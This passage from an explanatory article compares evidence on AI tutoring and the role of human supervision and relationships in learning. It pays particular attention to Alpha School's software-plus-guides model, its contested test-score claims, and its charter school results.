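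*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite. Learning improved by 0.32 SD, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59, in classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools. The researchers measured learning with assessments that students could not use AI to complete, mostly supervised exams on paper. One possible explanation for the different results is that instructors who design a tool also change the course around it, while the Maryland assistant was mostly added to a course that stayed the same. The difference may also come from what the studies measured, since the Maryland study used final grades, which include coursework.

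### What a person brings besides a bond

In the school trials, routine seems to matter more than relationships for getting students to practise. The Tennessee students practised for half an hour a week because it was on their timetable. Robinson's human tutors spent time building relationships with students, but where the routine was weak they added only one to four minutes of practice. Khan also cites a trial in India in which supervised Khan Academy practice at school raised scores by 0.45 SD (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*).

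Human tutors have the same attendance problem when sessions are optional. Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026), in *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, offered struggling students in Toronto an online tutor to supervise their Khan Academy practice one-to-one at home for about an hour a week. Maths scores rose by 0.06 SD, but the margin of error includes zero. Students enjoyed maths more, but the researchers concluded that the programme needed to do more to get them to meet their tutors regularly.

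Experts disagree about how much the bond matters. In Langreo (2026), *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, calls relationships a key part of students' persistence. Matthew Kraft, an education economist at Brown University, agrees that lasting relationships can motivate students, but says that personalised learning can work without them if schools organise the software well.

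Both can be right, because a person beside a student does several jobs. She gets the session started, notices when the student is playing a game instead of working, and can offer help before the student asks. If she comes back every week, the student may also start to care what she thinks. Robinson's human tutors did all of this at once but didn't teach, so her trials can't show which part produced the extra stories. Her team also didn't report how close the children felt to their tutors.

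A bond might matter most for the parts of learning that a schedule can't ensure. The Tennessee students turned up and did their exercises, but they rarely asked about their mistakes. Some students may find it easier to admit confusion to an adult they trust. Others would rather ask a machine, and some of those who said so also doubted that an AI tutor could care about them.

One way round the problem is to draw on students' existing bond with their teacher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on another of Jing Liu's studies, in which 6,000 middle school students in Arizona used a maths website called Goblins. Students could have spoken conversations with a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, which is high for school software, although only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week. Liu thinks the avatar made students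 want to use the website, but the study could not isolate the avatar's effect because there was no group with a generic avatar and the teachers also chose the problems. Students who used Goblins more scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students, but this may only be because they were keener on maths.

### A trial that would separate them

Researchers could separate the effects of supervision and the bond by assigning them independently. Every student in the trial would have the same AI tutor and three timetabled half-hour sessions a week, so that routine is equal for all. Half of the students, chosen at random, would also have a supervisor who keeps them on task and comes over after a mistake. Supervisors would change every session, so students would have little chance to get attached to any of them.

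Separately, half of the students get a ten-minute talk each week with the same adult all year. She asks how things are going, looks at the student's work on the software, agrees with the student on something to finish and asks about it the next week. The other half spend those ten minutes playing a maths game with a different adult each time, so they get as much adult attention without the relationship. This gives four groups.

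| | Different adult each week | Same adult all year |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor during practice | Routine only | Routine and bond |
| Changing supervisors during practice | Routine and supervision | Routine, supervision and bond |

The software would log how long students practised and how often they asked for help after a mistake, a rate with plenty of room to rise from 17%. To check that bonds had formed, someone outside the project would ask the students whether any adult in the project cared how they did. If supervision alone raised practice and scores, schools could use whichever staff were free. If students with a regular adult asked for more help even when nobody was supervising them, the bond would have an effect that supervision can't.

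The adults should then step back for the last six weeks while the timetable stays the same. Students who keep practising have probably formed a habit, while those who stop were probably practising for the adult. Researchers would have to warn students from the start that the talks would end, because some will have grown attached by then.

Such a trial would need about 1,600 students to detect an effect of 0.10 SD on test scores, even if their earlier scores explained half of the variation in the later ones. That is more than four times as many as in Robinson's two trials. It would also need dozens of regular adults, so that one unusually gifted person could not produce the result. Testing whether supervision and a bond strengthen each other would take several times as many students.

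The talks would still combine care with accountability, because the same adult asks about a student's week and about the unfinished exercise. Another group could talk with an adult who never mentions the work. Some schools already leave most academic teaching to software and pay adults mainly to motivate students, and separating care from accountability could help them decide how those adults should spend their time.

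## Alpha School: software teaches and adults motivate

At Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, software teaches the academic subjects in the morning. The adults, whom the school calls guides, motivate and support students but don't teach lessons. MacKenzie Price co-founded the school in Austin, Texas, in 2014. The technology billionaire Joe Liemandt has since put $1 billion into it, according to The Texas Tribune, which investigated the company with ProPublica in 2026.

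### A day at Alpha

The most detailed account of the school is Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous entry in the blog's review contest by a parent who moved the family to Austin to try the school for a year. The parent describes a branch for gifted students. The children arrived at 8:30, did a group activity and then logged in to a dashboard that listed their required lessons, usually 8 to 12. A typical lesson was a short video followed by problems, with an explanation after each mistake. If a child kept getting stuck, the software prompted them to book a call with a remote teacher, often in Brazil. Every 20 to 30 minutes the children took a break and ran around outside.

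The school advertises two hours of academic work a day. With the breaks and the group activity, the morning took about three and a half hours.

In the afternoon, students took workshops in subjects like debate, chess and robotics. At the main Austin school, a fifth-grade class bought and ran a small rental property. Students also worked through a personal checklist with tasks such as assembling furniture or giving a talk to 300 people.

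The school had about one guide for every five students. Guides earned between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, while teachers in Austin averaged about $40,000. The school also paid students in its own currency, which they could spend on toys or clothes. A child earned about a dollar for finishing the day's lessons and more for extra lessons.

The parent thinks the rewards matter at least as much as the software. The summer before they joined, the children used iXL, the practice website that supplies most of the school's lessons, and every session was a fight. Once enrolled, they asked to do extra iXL lessons at the park.

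### How much of it is AI

According to the parent, the children's lessons in 2024–25 used no generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The software mostly chose exercises from existing websites and brought topics back just before students were likely to forget them. It also tracked clicks and eye movements to estimate whether students were paying attention.

The company has since used generative AI to write lessons. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* describes internal documents in which staff found that faulty AI-written lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". Alpha called the report inaccurate and misleading in a statement to Here & Now's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). Carl Hendrick, a senior learning scientist at the company, trains AI models to teach, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach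 a billion kids. Should it?*

Even so, students don't have an AI tutor that talks to them like a person. Alpha School's *Alpha Bans ChatGPT in Academics. Here's Why* calls chatbots "cheatbots" and says that students would probably be confused if asked about their AI tutor, because to them it is just a set of apps.

As CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students* and The Week's *Alpha School replaces teachers with AI. Is the future of education here?* report, software has taken over instruction at Alpha. But students spend the whole day with adults, and at the parent's branch there were far more adults per student than in most schools. Alpha therefore doesn't test whether AI can replace a student's bond with a teacher, although the headlines suggest that it does. In the amount of human contact, it is AI tutoring with human support, extended to a whole school. The guides are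 people, so care doesn't have to be simulated.

Alpha School uses software to teach and adults, called guides, to motivate students, whereas teachers normally do both. If students do well there and also form strong bonds with their guides, a school could use software for lessons without losing the relationships between students and adults.

### More time for students

Alpha argues that this division gives students more human contact. Citing figures from the consultancy McKinsey, it says teachers spend less than half their working time directly with students. In its view, if software takes over lectures and marking, adults can spend that time mentoring. During the morning session, guides meet with students one at a time to encourage them and talk about what they find difficult.

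This is plausible, but much of the extra contact comes from hiring more adults. In a two-hour session, a guide with five students can give each up to 24 minutes. The parent reports that the company's charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run, have one guide for every 20 students, which leaves six minutes each. The software does help, since even six minutes could be more individual attention than students get from a teacher who lectures for most of the lesson.

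The software may also save less time than Alpha promises. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, reports that students at two Houston public schools trying it have spent longer on the apps than planned, which has cut into other activities. Guides and parents at Alpha's own schools told *Wired* that students worked late into the night to meet their goals.

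### Getting to know a student by teaching her

The main objection to Alpha's division is that adults get to know students and earn their trust largely by teaching them. Daisy Christodoulou, an English writer on education, admires much of Alpha's approach. But Alpha's guides don't have to know what the students are learning, and in *The great Alpha debate* (2026) she doubts that a school can separate the content of lessons from the adults who motivate students. She points to research on how much young children learn from gestures and from looking at the same thing as an adult.

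Kelly Miller, who co-wrote the Harvard study in which students learned a lot from an AI physics tutor, has a similar concern. She uses AI to cover the basics so she can spend class time on harder problems with her students. She asks "what's the point?" if there is no relationship between teacher and student.

The boy who struggled with fractions shows what could be lost. His teacher had read his work, so she knew that he added the tops and then the bottoms. She asked the questions in class, so she noticed that he had stopped putting his hand up. When she told him he could manage the harder worksheet, he had reason to believe her, because she knew both the worksheet and his mistakes. At Alpha, a guide might see on a dashboard that he was rushing and getting 60% right, and could encourage him to slow down. But if he didn't understand common denominators, he would ask a remote teacher, and the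 guide might never hear the question.

On the other hand, parents often motivate children in subjects they couldn't teach, and a guide with a dashboard may know more about a child's daily work than a teacher with 25 students has time to find out. In *The Alpha School Debate*, Wexler describes Elle, an Alpha student who was at the 50th percentile in science in third grade. Her guide told her she could reach the 99th and promised her a cart of pink merchandise from Amazon if she got to the 90th. Eight weeks later she was at the 95th. Elle says that both the merchandise and her guide's confidence motivated her. The story doesn't show how much each contributed, and she told it in one of Alpha's own videos, but it suggests that an adult's expectations can matter to a student the adult doesn't teach.

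When software does the teaching, students probably lose more in some subjects than in others. Software can spot the mistake in a sum, but an adult can learn how a student thinks by reading an essay. Wexler asks whether any human reads what Alpha's students write. She would also rather have students discuss novels and history with a teacher and classmates than limit human interaction to the afternoon workshops.

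Teachers' unions object more broadly. Aaron Chapin, president of PSEA, a Pennsylvania union with about 177,000 members, said AI could help teachers but "never replace a teacher guiding a student's learning" (PSEA, 2025). Arthur Steinberg of the American Federation of Teachers' Pennsylvania branch compared a district that replaces teachers with AI to a student who has AI write an essay. The unions have jobs to protect, but they could still be right about what students would lose.

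Hendrick replies that many children don't have a good teacher now, because teaching quality varies enormously even within a school, whereas a company can improve its software in every classroom at once. This is a good argument for using software to explain fractions, but it doesn't apply to children's relationships with adults, because guides presumably vary as much as teachers in how well they get on with children.

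### What the test scores can show

Alpha School advertises that its students' scores grow 2.6 times as fast as expected on MAP, a test that millions of American students take up to three times a year. The expected growth is the median for students of the same age who started with the same score. Alpha calls twice that amount "2x growth".

Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, explains why averaging these multiples is misleading. A third grader who reads at an average level might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter, so a 14-point gain would be 2x. But a ninth grader at the 90th percentile in reading is expected to gain only 0.23 points from autumn to spring. If that student gains 2 points, which is within normal random variation, it counts as about 9x. Averaging that result with a classmate's expected growth would give about 5x for the pair. One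 Alpha parent says the company calculates its schoolwide figure this way.

The *New York Times* obtained some of Alpha's internal data in October 2026. According to Arshad, 42% of students met the 2x goal in both maths and reading. Among students who started at or below the national median in maths, 37% met the maths goal by winter.

These figures fall well short of the advertising but could still be better than other schools' results. Only about half of comparable students nationally reach even 1x, so fewer than half would reach 2x, and the exact share depends on age. For the ninth grader, 2x is less than half a point, and nearly half of similar students would reach it by chance. Without the same calculation for similar students elsewhere, the 42% doesn't show how much the school adds.

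A similar group would be hard to find. Tuition is $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*, and the school turns away children who can't focus on a screen for 20 minutes. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect "who's attending the school, not the experience of the kid attending". Alpha also gives students prizes for good MAP scores, so they may try harder on the test than other children. The company has not released the underlying data, so independent researchers can't check any of this.

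Results outside the private campuses are much weaker. In the table, the home-use figures come from the parent's review and those for the two charter schools come from The Texas Tribune.

| Where students used the software | Adult support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's private campuses | One guide to about five students at the parent's branch | 2.6 times expected growth, by Alpha's own calculation |
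| At home, in a pilot | No guides or school rewards | About the expected growth |
| Online charter school in Arizona | One guide to 20 students planned | 28% proficient in English and 10% in maths; Alpha had predicted 65% and 60% |
| Existing charter school in Austin | Not reported | Share of students at grade level fell from 10% to zero |

Students in the home pilot used the same software as students on campus but seem to have done much worse. This fits the school trials of AI tutors, in which students left alone with software rarely used it enough. But students at home had no guides, no rewards and no classmates, so the pilot can't show which of the three mattered. The parent expects it was the rewards. Families who try a home programme may also differ from those who pay for a campus.

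The charter schools are also imperfect tests. The one in Austin was already facing closure for poor results, and the Arizona scores don't show how far behind students were when they joined. Even so, the results show that Alpha's predictions were far too optimistic for students it had not selected by tuition.

There is even less evidence about Alpha's effect on human relationships. Its headline figures are all test scores, and nobody seems to have published any measure of its students' friendships or how close they feel to their guides. Individual accounts conflict. The parent's six-year-old began to behave better at school, where guides rewarded respect and teamwork. But CNN reports that about half a dozen families at the campus in Brownsville, a much poorer Texas city, raised concerns in 2023–24, including about anxiety caused by the software's targets. Other parents praised the school.

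Researchers could ask Alpha's students to name their friends and any adult at school who knows them well, then ask the same of students at other small private schools. Size matters to the comparison because adults in a small school can know every child well, whether or not they teach. Arshad puts Alpha at about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses, and Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* puts the first Austin campus at 250, so the others would average about 25.

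### Charter applications and growth

By March 2026 the company had applied to open charter schools in at least 10 states, but only Arizona had given approval. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reviewed applications in six states and found that officials in all six worried about what would happen to teachers' role. One Utah official thought the adults might act more like "a life coach". Many also doubted that two hours a day was enough to cover the curriculum.

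Pennsylvania's refusal in January 2025 was one of the harshest. Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025) quotes a letter in which the state called the model "untested" and complained that the application did not list the courses the school would offer. The Texas State Board of Education turned the company down in the summer of 2025, although the state's education commissioner had recommended approval.

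Alpha has grown anyway, mostly through private schools. It planned to expand from about a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year. In Texas, most of its more than 30 in-person and online campuses have joined a new voucher programme, which uses public money to pay for private tuition. The state office that runs the programme checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives a standardised test each year, but it doesn't consider whether the teaching works.

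Public schools in Texas and South Carolina have also adopted Alpha's software, with over 2,600 students between them, according to Arshad. These schools can't remove students who struggle, and they don't have the prizes Alpha's private campuses offer. Alpha says motivation is 90% of the solution, so a district that adopts the software without more adults or rewards may get little of the benefit.
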